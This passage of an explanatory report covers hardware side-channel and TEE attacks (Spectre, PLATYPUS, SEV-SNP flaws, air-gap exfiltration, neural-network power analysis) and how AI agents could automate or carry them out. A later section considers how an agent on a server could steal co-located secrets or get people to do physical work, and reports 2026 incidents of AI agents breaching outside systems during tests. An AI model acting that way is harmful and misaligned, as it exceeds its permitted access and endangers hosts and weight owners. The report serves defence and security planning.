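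All three together would take 274 GB, equal to 27 per cent of the data. A cloud company would have to buy that much extra memory or rent out fewer virtual machines per server. The effect on speed is harder to predict, because it depends on how often the processor finds a counter in its cache. A program that works through memory in order would run better than one that jumps around a large database, since one read brings in eight counters. Chuang and colleagues say combining large memory with the old guarantees needs further research.

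The remedies also depend on each other. Counters alone would defeat an attacker who only reads, but an attacker who can restore an old counter can make the ciphertexts repeat again. Tags alone leave the ciphertexts as repetitive as before, so Intel's cryptographic integrity mode, available on its 5th-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models, does not protect against an attacker who only reads. It is still worth switching on, and Intel recommends it as additional protection against attacks such as Battering RAM.

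Chip makers could reduce the overhead by giving full protection only to the data that need it most. TEE.fail targets keys, and DDRop targets page tables and other control records, all of which take up little space. A region the size of the original SGX's 512 MB could probably hold them. Model weights are thousands of times larger, but they don't change while the model is running, so an observer who sees the same ciphertext again learns only that the weights are still there. A split design would still have to stop attackers from replacing current data with stale data in the rest of memory, and someone would have to choose correctly which data belong in the protected region.

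Another option is to secure the connection between the processor and the memory module instead of the memory's contents. If the two shared a key and numbered their messages, the ciphertext passing through an interposer would differ each time, and a dropped write would leave a gap in the numbering. This would need no tree and almost no extra memory, but it would require new modules with encryption circuits. Customers would also have to trust whoever made and delivered the modules. De Meulemeester and colleagues already list the supply chain as a route of attack, since somebody could swap in a tampered module before the server is installed.

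Owners of existing servers can't buy any of this yet. Programmers can protect particular keys by mixing a fresh random number into sensitive values every time they store them, so that equal values no longer look equal. This slows the program down, and one forgotten variable can undo the protection. It also doesn't stop vanishing writes, which happen at a level programs can't detect. Otherwise, customers have to rely on keeping attackers away from the memory slots.

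## Must the attacker be near the machine?

Locked doors protect memory slots well, because an attacker must be at the machine to fit an interposer. But software can read some of the sensors built into processors, so an attacker may not need a probe to measure power use, although people often assume that side channels in general require physical access. Software can also affect the hardware physically, as in Rowhammer, where a program flips bits in memory it has no permission to write to.

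### The processor's own energy meter

Intel processors contain an energy meter called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), which helps the chip stay within its power and heat limits. Lipp, Kogler and colleagues used it to steal keys in *PLATYPUS*, and Intel disclosed the problem in November 2020. On Linux, any program could read the meter from a file without administrator rights.

The meter updates at most once every 50 millionths of a second. A 4 GHz processor completes 200,000 cycles in that time, so one reading cannot isolate a single instruction. By running the same instruction thousands of times, the researchers could tell one instruction from another and see how many ones its data contained. They then used correlation, as an attacker with an oscilloscope would, to recover AES keys from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and from an SGX enclave. This took 26 hours on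 a quiet machine and up to 277 hours under realistic conditions.

An attacker who controls the operating system can work much faster. They can interrupt an enclave just before an instruction finishes, so that the processor keeps restarting that instruction while the meter adds up the energy. Lipp and colleagues recovered an RSA key from an enclave in 100 minutes this way.

Linux now lets only administrators read the meter. This stops ordinary programs from exploiting it and mainly inconveniences programmers who want to measure how much energy their software uses. But it doesn't protect SGX, which is meant to resist even a hostile administrator. Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* treats attacks on trusted execution environments such as SGX separately from attacks by one ordinary program on another. To counter them, Intel changed its processors' microcode, the low-level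 code inside the chip, so that the readings reveal less about the data when SGX is on. Even without these fixes, one older processor in the PLATYPUS tests didn't reveal its data, because it estimated its energy use instead of measuring it.

Researchers later recovered AES keys from Intel's TDX using a separate energy reading meant for managing servers. Intel replied that such attacks were out of scope for its current products. AMD (2026) published a bulletin about power side channels that expose secrets in protected virtual machines.

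Software can cause faults as well as take measurements. In the Plundervolt attack, published in 2019, researchers used a control meant for saving power to lower an Intel processor's supply voltage. The resulting errors let them recover keys from inside SGX. Intel's fix disabled the control on machines that use SGX.

### Clock speeds that depend on data

Constant-time code takes a fixed number of clock cycles, but the length of a cycle can change. Processors raise their clock speed when power and temperature allow, and lower it when either reaches its limit. Processing data that makes more wires switch draws more power, so it can lower the clock speed of a busy processor. A calculation of three billion cycles takes one second at 3 GHz and 3.3 milliseconds longer at 2.99 GHz. Someone elsewhere on the network can measure that difference by timing the replies, without a power meter.

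In 2022, Yingchen Wang and colleagues used this effect, which they named Hertzbleed, to steal keys for SIKE, the encryption method that SleepWalk also attacked. They used the same kind of specially constructed messages, which changed power use enough to affect the clock. They recovered the full key from Cloudflare's version in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89 hours, although both used constant-time code.

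Turning off the feature that raises the clock speed prevents most of the leak, but it slows everything the computer does. Intel and AMD didn't plan to change their microcode. Cloudflare and Microsoft made their software reject the special messages, which slowed SIKE's decryption by about 5 and 11 per cent respectively. That check protects only SIKE. Most encryption methods lack such an easy way to amplify the signal, so Hertzbleed doesn't show that a remote attacker can steal any key in a day or two. Changing the key every day would also have interrupted these attacks and the attacks on AES through the energy meter, but not the 100-minute attack on RSA.

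### Spectre and Meltdown

Fetching data from DRAM takes hundreds of cycles, so processors predict what a program will do next and start on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in the cache. Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in January 2018, recover secrets from the traces this leaves in the cache.

Suppose a program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading it. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the next one will be valid too. The attacker then asks for a position far outside the list, where a secret byte is stored. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret byte and uses its value to choose which of 256 places in memory to load next. When the check fails, the processor cancels the work, but the place it loaded remains in the cache. The attacker can find that place by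 timing a read of each of the 256. If place number 83 is the fast one, the secret byte is 83.

Spectre makes a program leak its own data in this way. Meltdown exploited a simpler flaw. The processor fetched the operating system's data before it had finished checking whether the program was allowed to see it. Researchers could read up to 503 kilobytes a second, enough to copy 16 gigabytes in about nine hours. Operating systems stopped Meltdown by removing nearly all of their own memory from the memory map each program uses, which slows programs that call on the operating system often. Spectre is harder to eliminate because processors get much of their speed from guessing ahead.

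Neither attack requires anyone to touch the machine. Spectre can run from a web page that the victim opens. Schwarz and colleagues developed a version called NetSpectre that runs no attacker code on the target, and it leaked about 15 bits an hour over a local network. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 17 hours, provided the attacker knew where the key was in memory.

Researchers keep finding flaws of this kind. Kovacs (2026) reports in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that a group called VUSec disclosed another Spectre attack in September 2026. The attack targets compilers that translate code while a program is running, such as those in web browsers. New flaws keep appearing partly because every shortcut in a processor needs some record of past activity, and chip makers rarely document these records fully. Fixes also tend to block a known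 route to the leftover data without removing the data, so a researcher who finds another route has a new attack.

The search for such flaws is also becoming more automatic. Researchers sent AMD a report on TREVEX, a tool that looks for them without using information about the chip's internal workings. AMD concluded that the variant they reported belonged to a flaw it had recorded in 2021. That is mildly reassuring about the number of different flaws, but it also means that the old flaw was still present.

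Chip makers often leave the defence to programmers. After researchers reported another side channel in May 2026, AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) recommended constant-time code. Such code helps against leaks that depend on which addresses a program uses, but it doesn't prevent the processor from leaking data that it has already loaded. Hertzbleed showed that it doesn't always keep the running time constant either.

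### AMD's protected virtual machines

Unlike ordinary virtual machines, those protected by SEV-SNP are meant to keep customers' data secret even if an attacker controls the cloud host, and customers pay for that protection. A fair test of SEV-SNP therefore gives the attacker control of all the cloud company's software, including the UEFI, the firmware that starts the server. The attacker could be a dishonest employee or, as SecurityWeek points out about one of these attacks, an intruder in the cloud company's systems, who could be anywhere in the world.

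In *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), the attacker controls the hypervisor and the UEFI. Because the table of page owners has not been set up, the attacker can switch on a virtual machine's debug mode after the customer has checked its attestation. Each try has a 50 per cent chance of success, as in DDRop, and in 1,006 experiments the attack took an average of 1.97 tries and under two milliseconds. The attacker can then read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation.

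AMD's firmware updates for Fabricked cover its Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 server chips. The researchers tested their own server rather than a rented one, partly because a mistake might have disabled a cloud company's machine. Some motherboards accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, which could stop an intruder from installing a malicious UEFI. This requirement would be less of an obstacle to a cloud company that designs its own motherboards.

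Mior corrupts the same table and also requires control of the hypervisor and the UEFI. In addition, it needs a device, such as a graphics card, to stand in for the memory. XCA calls the attack software-only, which is fair if the server already contains a suitable card. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attack gave access to a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding turned on. The team also made a malicious virtual machine pass attestation as a harmless one. They tested only one Zen 5 chip and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

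AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior dated August 2026, but planned to give server makers the full platform update only in December. The fix for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior, because the two attacks use separate flaws.

An attacker who controls only the hypervisor can carry out Skyfall. The hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start after the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state into its cache, and the processor then skips its usual cleanup. The hypervisor can recover this data through a timing flaw that AMD disclosed in 2025. AMD had already issued defences against that flaw, but *SKYFALL* explains that they had gaps, and that the processor's shortcut for finding data in the cache also covered addresses not previously known to be exposed.

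The researchers recovered a disk encryption key from a test virtual machine. They had changed the machine's own operating system to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, its smallest and fastest storage. A real attacker couldn't do that, but the researchers say a known method of running a virtual machine one instruction at a time would work instead. AMD lists a microcode fix from August 2026 and planned to send server makers a platform update in November.

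*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that achieves a fault attack's result without any physical disturbance. An attacker who controls the server changes a hidden processor setting while running a program on the same core as the victim. This shifts the pointer that the virtual machine uses to keep track of its temporary data, and the attacker exploits the resulting errors. The attack can recover a 2048-bit RSA key from a single faulty signature, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). AMD released microcode updates in 2025. Operators can also stop each core from running two programs at once, but this usually reduces how much work the server can do.

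### A root secret that no update can replace

A patch protects customers only if the cloud company installs it, and the cloud company may be the attacker. SEV-SNP therefore ties a chip's attestation key to its firmware version. Each chip has a secret root seed *R*, set in fuses at the factory. Leaving out some details, firmware version *v* gets

*S*_v = *H*(*H*(…*H*(*R*)…)), with *H* applied 255 − *v* times,

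where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who breaks version 3 can apply *H* once more to get the secret for version 2, but can't work back to the secret for version 4. A customer who insists on version 4 is therefore safe from flaws in version 3, as long as nobody learns *R*.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed *R* from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, without physical access. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to replace the firmware in its flash chip, which many servers allow over a remote management connection. In 2021, other researchers had obtained the same seed by glitching the voltage, which usually requires opening the server's case.

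Shen and Qin first run their own code on the security processor by loading old firmware with a known flaw. AMD had dealt with that flaw in 2021 by raising the version number, so that the old firmware would produce only outdated keys. But Shen and Qin found that the chip stops software from reading the fuses that store *R* but not from writing to them. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back. If trying to set a bit to 1 changes the attestation key, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1. Each test requires a restart, so reading all 256 bits would take about 21 hours if a restart takes five minutes. They also describe a second way to reach the seed.

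The attacker can then forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released. AMD told the researchers that it saw no need to act because the attack depends on the older flaw. This answer is weak because the older flaw is in code on the chip that no update can change, and AMD's fix for it works only while *R* stays secret. Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips have an extra check that blocks the first step. For Milan chips, the safest course is to refuse their attestation reports whenever the cloud company is a possible attacker.

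Patching also takes time when a fix exists. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 flaws of all kinds in one month, and that fixes for some were still pending or unavailable.

### Machines with no network connection

Disconnecting a computer from every network, which engineers call an air gap, stops attackers from sending it messages, but it doesn't necessarily stop a malicious program already on the computer from sending data out.

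In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the general problem of a customer who gives private data to a program somebody else wrote and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to its author. Forbidding the program to write files or send messages isn't enough, because it might hide the data in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program can detect the pattern. Lampson thought that a supervisor could block such covert channels by making the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern the customer had set in advance, for example by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. This could be inefficient, so he also suggested limiting how many bits can escape and letting the customer decide whether that is acceptable.

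Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have measured many ways for malware to send data from air-gapped computers. These are the best figures from some of their studies. The greatest range and the highest rate don't always go together:

| Study | What carries the data | Greatest range | Highest rate | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper (2014) | Radio from a display cable | 7 metres | 480 bits a second | Half a second |
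| BitWhisper (2015) | Heat | 40 centimetres | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours |
| Fansmitter (2016) | Fan noise | 8 metres | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes |
| ODINI (2018) | Magnetic fields from the processor | 1.5 metres | 40 bits a second | 6 seconds |
| RAMBO (2024) | Radio from memory | 7 metres | 1,000 bits a second | A quarter of a second |

At its top speed, RAMBO's range fell to about three metres. All of these methods need malware on the computer, which someone has to bring in, perhaps on a USB stick or in a tampered update. They also need a receiver nearby, although for some of them this could be an infected phone in an employee's pocket. The studies therefore show data leaking across an air gap only from computers that were already infected.

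The amount of data matters as much as the distance. At 1,000 bits a second, RAMBO could send a key almost at once but would need about 250 years to send a terabyte of model weights. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights would only need RAMBO to send the key that decrypts them.

Noise is a weaker defence here than against a side channel, because the sender is cooperating and can add error correction. If noise flips each bit with probability *p*, a channel that sends *B* bits a second can still carry up to

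*B* × (1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*))

bits a second without errors. Jamming that flips 10 per cent of the bits cuts 1,000 bits a second to about 530. Even if it flips 45 per cent, which is close to pure chance, about 7 bits a second remain, enough in theory to send a 256-bit key in 36 seconds.

Keeping receivers away from a sensitive computer works better than putting the computer in a metal enclosure, which blocks radio but can let through the magnetic fields in the ODINI study. Organisations can ban phones and other receivers from the surrounding area, as governments did when they controlled zones around their cipher machines. The most useful defence is usually to control which software and storage devices reach the computer, since these attacks need malware inside it to send the data.

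### Access required by each attack

| Attack | Control over the computer's software | Presence near the computer | What the attacker can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertzbleed | None, but can send it messages | None | A SIKE key |
| NetSpectre | None, but can send it messages | None | About 15 bits of memory an hour |
| Spectre | An ordinary program or a web page | None | Data from other programs |
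| Meltdown | An ordinary program | None | The operating system's memory |
| RAMBleed | An ordinary program | None | An RSA key |
| PLATYPUS | An ordinary program for AES, the operating system for RSA | None | Keys, including from SGX |
| Skyfall | The hypervisor | None | A virtual machine's registers and the keys in them |
| StackWarp | The hypervisor | None | An RSA key and control of a virtual machine |
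| Fabricked | The hypervisor and UEFI | None | A virtual machine's memory and forged attestations |
| Mior | The hypervisor and UEFI | None, if a suitable device is installed | A virtual machine's memory and forged attestations |
| EPYC Milan seed extraction | The hypervisor and all replaceable firmware | None | Forged attestations for any firmware version |
| RAMBO | Malware already inside | A receiver within 7 metres | Small amounts of any data the malware can read |
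| Radio attack on GnuPG | None, but can send it messages | An antenna within half a metre | An RSA key |
| DDRop | The hypervisor | One short visit to fit an interposer | A virtual machine's memory and forged attestations |
| TEE.fail | The operating system or hypervisor | An interposer on the memory | Signing keys, including Intel attestation keys |
| Cold boot | None | Possession of the computer | Disk encryption keys |

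## Do AI systems make these attacks cheaper?

The parts for the device that defeats Intel's newest memory protection cost $159, so most of the cost of a hardware attack is now skilled labour. The attack on the Infineon chip took two years to develop. AI could reduce the labour cost by analysing measurements, or by finding attacks and adapting them to new machines. An AI agent, which can write programs, run them and act on the results, might also attack the server it already runs on. The evidence that AI helps with analysis is much stronger than the evidence that agents can carry out these attacks by themselves.

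### What neural networks add to power analysis

To recover an AES key by correlation, a person has to choose a model of the leak, such as Hamming weight, line up the traces and work out how any masking behaves. A neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers fit a set of examples, can learn much of this from the traces. The attacker gets a copy of the target device, runs it with known keys and trains the network to tell from a trace the value of the byte the device was handling. For each trace from the real target, the network then gives a probability for each of the 256 possible values. The attacker combines the traces by multiplying together the probabilities for each value. If each trace makes the right value twice as likely as a particular wrong one, ten traces make it about a thousand times as likely.

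Neural networks help attackers most against masking. Suppose a device splits a secret bit into two random shares and processes them at different moments, drawing more power when a share is 1. The shares match if the secret is 0 and differ if it is 1. The average power at either moment is the same for both secrets, but an attacker can read the bit by comparing the two moments. An attacker who doesn't know where the shares appear in a trace of 100,000 measurements has about five billion pairs to consider. A network can learn from example traces which moments to compare.

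Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, suit this task because they are good at relating distant parts of a long input. They can also weaken random delays as a defence. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes a transformer called TransNet that can handle misaligned traces and masking but has trouble with very long traces.

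The method requires the attacker to control a copy of the device. A copy is easy to get for a security token sold to the public, but much harder for a chip that one company makes for its own data centres.

### Results against protected devices

*Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2023) shows how general the method can be. The Google researchers used a transformer called GPAM to attack four protected versions of ECDSA signing without preparing the traces by hand. They trained it on one chip and tested it on another of the same type, so it couldn't succeed by memorising one device's quirks. GPAM identified the first four bits of the secret number used to make a signature 72 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the version, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing.

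Four bits out of 256 are enough because a known mathematical method can combine small hints from many signatures into the private key. Each signature supplies at most four bits, so the attacker needs at least 64 signatures. The versions were made for research and were not products. Some hid the secret number with random numbers of at least 128 bits, a length that specialists had thought safe and four times that used in the Infineon chip.

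Gammell and Roy (2026) successfully attacked masked AES with much simpler software. In *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets*, they used a standard transformer and changed only how it takes in a trace and gives its answers. Earlier researchers had often kept only about 1 per cent of each trace, around the point where they expected a leak, and attacked one key byte. Gammell and Roy used whole traces and attacked all sixteen bytes at once.

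They tested it on ASCAD, a public collection of traces from masked AES-128. The network could usually predict the key from a single trace. On one version of the collection, the network got a particular byte right 99.97 per cent of the time, compared with 95.94 per cent for GPAM. If it did as well on all sixteen bytes, it would get the complete key right at least 99.5 per cent of the time. Training took at most 3.34 hours on one NVIDIA A6000, the workstation card used in the GPUHammer experiments.

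One trace can be enough, even though the rough formula for masking gives 10,000 traces for two shares at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01. The formula assumes a faint signal and one measurement of each share, whereas a neural network can use every moment at which a share leaks. Masking gives little protection without enough noise, and a neural network exposes that weakness quickly.

This result may not generalise. Gammell and Roy tested only AES-128 with the simplest level of masking, and they warn that their comparisons with earlier work don't prove their design is better, because the studies used different amounts of computing and tuning. ASCAD has also been the main benchmark in this field since 2018, according to *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025). Researchers have had eight years to practise on the same kind of recording, so success there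 is weak evidence about a chip that nobody has studied.

A network can also classify most traces correctly without revealing a key. *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) tested hardware for ML-KEM, one of the lattice-based replacements for RSA, against an attack in which each classified trace contributes a clue and a separate program uses the clues to solve for the key. The program needs 6,000 clues if every classification is correct and up to 8,000 if 90 per cent are. The study counts an attack as a failure if accuracy is below 80 per cent. This threshold is useful for comparing designs, but a better solving program might work with less accurate clues.

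*AI-Assisted DL-SCA Hardware Attacks Will Transform the Threat Landscape*, from the chip designer Arm in about 2019, predicted much of this. It expected attackers to use computing power in place of human effort, but only against very valuable targets, because training needed powerful computers and huge amounts of labelled data. The computing is now cheap, at least for AES, but collecting the data still takes work because a neural network can't build a probe or get a clean signal from a chip.

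### AI agents as side-channel researchers

Besides analysing traces, an attacker has to decide what to measure. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this task to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, asking how an ordinary iPhone app could tell what the phone's owner was doing in other apps. The model suggested measurements such as free disk space, or how long the graphics processor took to finish a small job. Their system then rejected suggestions that Apple's rules made impossible and ran a quick experiment on the rest.

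Of 80 suggestions, 39 passed, and earlier studies of iPhones had reported none of those 39. Most of the failures were measurements that revealed too little, while ten relied on abilities that iPhone apps don't have. Researchers already knew that busy hardware responds more slowly, but not that so many ordinary functions expose this effect.

By combining measurements, the researchers' app could identify with 98.1 per cent accuracy which of 100 apps was open, and with 96.7 per cent accuracy which of 100 websites the owner was visiting. With only the newly found measurements, accuracy was 95.0 per cent for apps and 90.1 per cent for websites. The app could also distinguish actions within an app, such as turning on pregnancy tracking in the health app Flo. It passed Apple's review, although the researchers never released it. They reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026. The leaks are a serious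 privacy problem, but the researchers recovered no cryptographic keys and excluded power and radio measurements from the study.

Experts normally adapt a known attack to a new processor by hand, because small differences in timing can make the attack fail. *uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write working demonstrations of Spectre and of Prime+Probe, an older attack that infers a victim's cache use from timing. The models mostly failed on their own. GPT-4o produced a working Spectre demonstration in two of ten attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder produced none, and no model produced a working Prime+Probe demonstration.

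uGen gives the models reference notes about the parts they tend to get wrong, and tools for measuring the processor. With these, they succeeded in 60 to 100 per cent of runs on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The standard for success was modest. A Spectre demonstration had to recover at least half of a secret that the researchers had planted, and a Prime+Probe demonstration only had to detect a small difference in timing. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

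In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier stage of the work, in which an attacker finds out how an undocumented processor behaves. They wrote 26 questions about features that matter for Spectre, such as how far the processor runs ahead on a guess, and had AI agents design experiments to answer them. The agents were right in 81.3 per cent of attempts on one commercial processor and 83.0 per cent on a simulated one. On a second commercial processor, they reached conclusions on 23 of the questions, though some conclusions were partial. Other researchers had already demonstrated Spectre on both commercial processors.

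| Study | AI model | Reported AI cost | Human help | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | $1.98 to explore an app, and 22 cents for every ten suggestions | Setting up phones and accounts, and matching Android actions to iPhone ones | 39 ways to measure activity on an iPhone |
| Dipta and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder | $1.15 to $3.01 a run | Annotated examples of working attacks, and expert corrections to six notes | No new attack |
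| Lyu and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | About 13 million tokens (fragments of text) an attempt | Writing the questions | Measurements of a processor, but no new vulnerability |

Agents seem to find it harder to judge an experiment than to write one. In a version of uGen where one agent wrote the code and judged it without the notes, all ten attempts failed, and the agent often blamed the processor's defences or background noise. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar problem when their agents tested whether a processor fetches data in advance. The agents found a difference in timing, repeated the test three times and concluded that the processor did, without making the comparison that would rule out other causes. They reached the right answer after a program rejected conclusions that lacked this comparison. Dividing the work among five agents and adding this check raised the success rate on the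 first commercial processor from 17.5 per cent to 81.3 per cent.

Even an unreliable agent could be useful to a thief, because a stolen key is easy to check. Suppose an attempt costs $3 and one in a hundred yields a signing key. A success then costs $300 on average, and the thief can discard the 99 wrong answers by testing each against the public key. The one-in-a-hundred success rate is invented, since none of these studies tried to steal a real key. The prices also leave out the researchers' work on the systems, but Dipta and colleagues have published their code and reference notes, so later users don't have to repeat that work.

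### What an agent on a server could attempt

An agent with an ordinary account on a server can run programs there, which is all the access that Spectre and RAMBleed require. It can also test its code on the machine and try again, as the agents in uGen and ProcReverser did. It could therefore look for secrets belonging to other programs on the same hardware, but it would succeed only if the machine were vulnerable and held something worth stealing. It couldn't use the processor's energy meter on an updated Linux system, and a clumsy Rowhammer attempt might crash the server and attract attention.

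Skyfall, StackWarp and Fabricked all require at least control of the hypervisor, which an agent inside a rented virtual machine doesn't have. The agent would first have to break out or obtain an administrator's password, and on a server without a TEE it would then not need a side channel. But an agent that a cloud company uses to manage its servers may have an administrator's powers from the start, making it the kind of insider that a TEE is meant to resist.

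An AI agent with only software access cannot freeze a memory module or fit an interposer. It could design the circuit board and analyse the recordings, but it would have to pay, persuade or deceive a person to do the physical work. Stealing data by radio from an isolated computer also requires someone to put a receiver within range. Even a superintelligent attacker would need this help unless it already controlled a suitable machine nearby.

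For most AI agents, a side channel would also be a roundabout way to get a key. People give agents passwords and signing permissions so the agents can do useful work, and an agent can misuse these without measuring anything.

### The incidents of 2026

AI companies' agents broke into outside systems several times in 2026. In July, agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested similar behaviour in simulated networks.

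None of these cases appears to have involved a physical side channel, and Anthropic's involved ordinary misconfigurations. That fits the cost view and is better evidence than ordinary breach statistics, because a company can usually read the commands its own agents ran. It would therefore notice an attempt to hammer memory or time the cache much more easily than an unknown criminal's eavesdropping.

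But these agents were attacking networks, where ordinary flaws are common. An agent on a well-maintained server, with a valuable key in a TEE on the same processor, would have fewer easier alternatives to a side-channel attack. The incidents don't show what a capable agent would do in that situation.

### How defenders can use the same tools

Chipmakers have the most to gain from automated analysis. Bursztein and colleagues designed GPAM for engineers who need to know within hours or days whether a new circuit leaks, and can't wait for a specialist. Adapting it to a new design takes a few hours of computing. Engineers also have an advantage over attackers because they control the random numbers used for masking during training, and can use them to show the network exactly what to look for. They can fix a leak found before production by changing the circuit, but one found later may require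 replacing the chip.

Testing whole traces might also catch leaks where nobody expected them. The evaluators of Infineon's chip missed a flaw in a single step of making a signature. A network trained on traces of the whole signing process wouldn't need an evaluator to suspect that step first, but someone would still have to choose the secret nonce as its target. As with the simpler leakage test, a network's failure to find a leak doesn't prove there is none.

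On phones, defenders can use an automated search to test fixes as well as to find leaks. Apple had responded to earlier research partly by updating system statistics less often. Xu and colleagues found that slower updates barely affected their ability to identify apps, and they could still identify websites with over 90 per cent accuracy. Adding enough random noise to the readings cut accuracy for websites to nearly 30 per cent, but made the readings less useful to apps that need accurate numbers. A search costs a few dollars, so Apple could run one for every new version of its software.

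ProcReverser has a similar use for RISC-V processors, whose makers don't yet share a guaranteed way to stop Spectre. A defence that works on one chip may fail on another, so somebody has to test each one. Cloud companies could also watch for attacks in progress, as Arm suggested, by training software to recognise unusual use of power and memory. That might catch an agent hammering memory, but it can't catch someone with an antenna, because they change nothing on the machine.

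Dipta and colleagues argue that uGen helps defenders more than attackers because a laboratory demonstration is still far from a usable attack. That may be true today, but the gap will shrink as models improve, and a run costs attackers and defenders the same. A stronger argument is that one discovery by a defender can protect millions of machines, while an attacker has to target each one separately. That protection depends on the maker being able to fix the flaw and owners installing the fix. Intel's current server processors will keep their deterministic memory encryption for as long as they are in use, however cheaply AI finds new ways to exploit it. Automated research may therefore favour defenders on chips that are still in design and attackers on those already in data centres.

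## What can a data centre running AI guarantee?

A company can't replace all the processors in a data centre every time researchers find a new way to attack them. The security it can honestly promise customers depends on which keys those machines hold, what a thief could do with each key, and how far the company can limit the damage.

### The keys worth stealing

| Secret | What a thief could do with it | Can the owner undo the theft? |
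|---|---|---|
| The key that encrypts the model weights | Decrypt a stolen copy of the weights and run the model without restrictions | No, because a new key doesn't affect copies the thief already has |
| A chip's attestation key | Pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and read whatever customers send to it | Partly, because the chip maker can stop accepting the key but can't recover the data |
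| An AI agent's credentials, such as passwords and access tokens | Anything the agent had permission to do | Partly, because the owner can cancel them but may not be able to reverse a payment or a leak |

Losing one of these secrets can mean losing another. In a common design, an AI company stores its weights encrypted, and a separate server releases the key only to machines with a valid attestation. A thief can get the key by forging an attestation or by stealing the credentials of an agent that has permission to request it.

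Model weights are very expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, but estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. If stolen weights were worth what they cost to train, a $1,000 attack would be profitable on average if its chance of success exceeded one in 78,000.

### RAND's five security levels

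RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and ordinary commercial security tools |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | All keys in a key management system, and weights only on servers |
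| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, separate devices for weights, and regular searches for unauthorised equipment |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | TEEs, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, noise and delays to hide side channels, and formally verified hardware |

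In 2024, RAND thought that security level 5 (SL5) could not yet be achieved and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. But they overwhelmingly agreed that trusted execution environments (TEEs) were the right next step for protecting model weights, though these weren't yet ready for production.

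RAND's requirement for TEEs at SL4, meant to help stop intelligence agencies, came before the cheap interposer attacks of 2025 and 2026. An insider who controls a server's software and can visit it once may now be able to defeat its TEE with $159 of parts, and SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. TEEs are still worth having against intruders who can't reach the building, but against insiders they depend on one of RAND's SL3 measures, regular searches for unauthorised equipment.

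### What level have AI companies reached?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists the security of model weights among the subjects they share. It describes this part of the policies as measures that companies will take. These commitments aren't evidence that the measures are in place, so the policies don't show what a data centre can guarantee.

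A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model. The incident shows how an outside firm's access can get around a company's own controls. It isn't evidence that Anthropic's protection of the model's weights failed, because a group can reach a model without copying its weights.

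RAND researchers returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which deals with the methods and know-how behind AI models. These can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The researchers write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, which are ordinary good practice. The top two levels would require isolated facilities shielded against emissions and staff vetted to government standards, and might need government help.

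Because buildings like these take years to plan, people drafting a detailed standard for SL5 have started with construction and hardware, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Until then, no AI company can credibly promise to keep its weights from a major state that makes stealing them a top priority.

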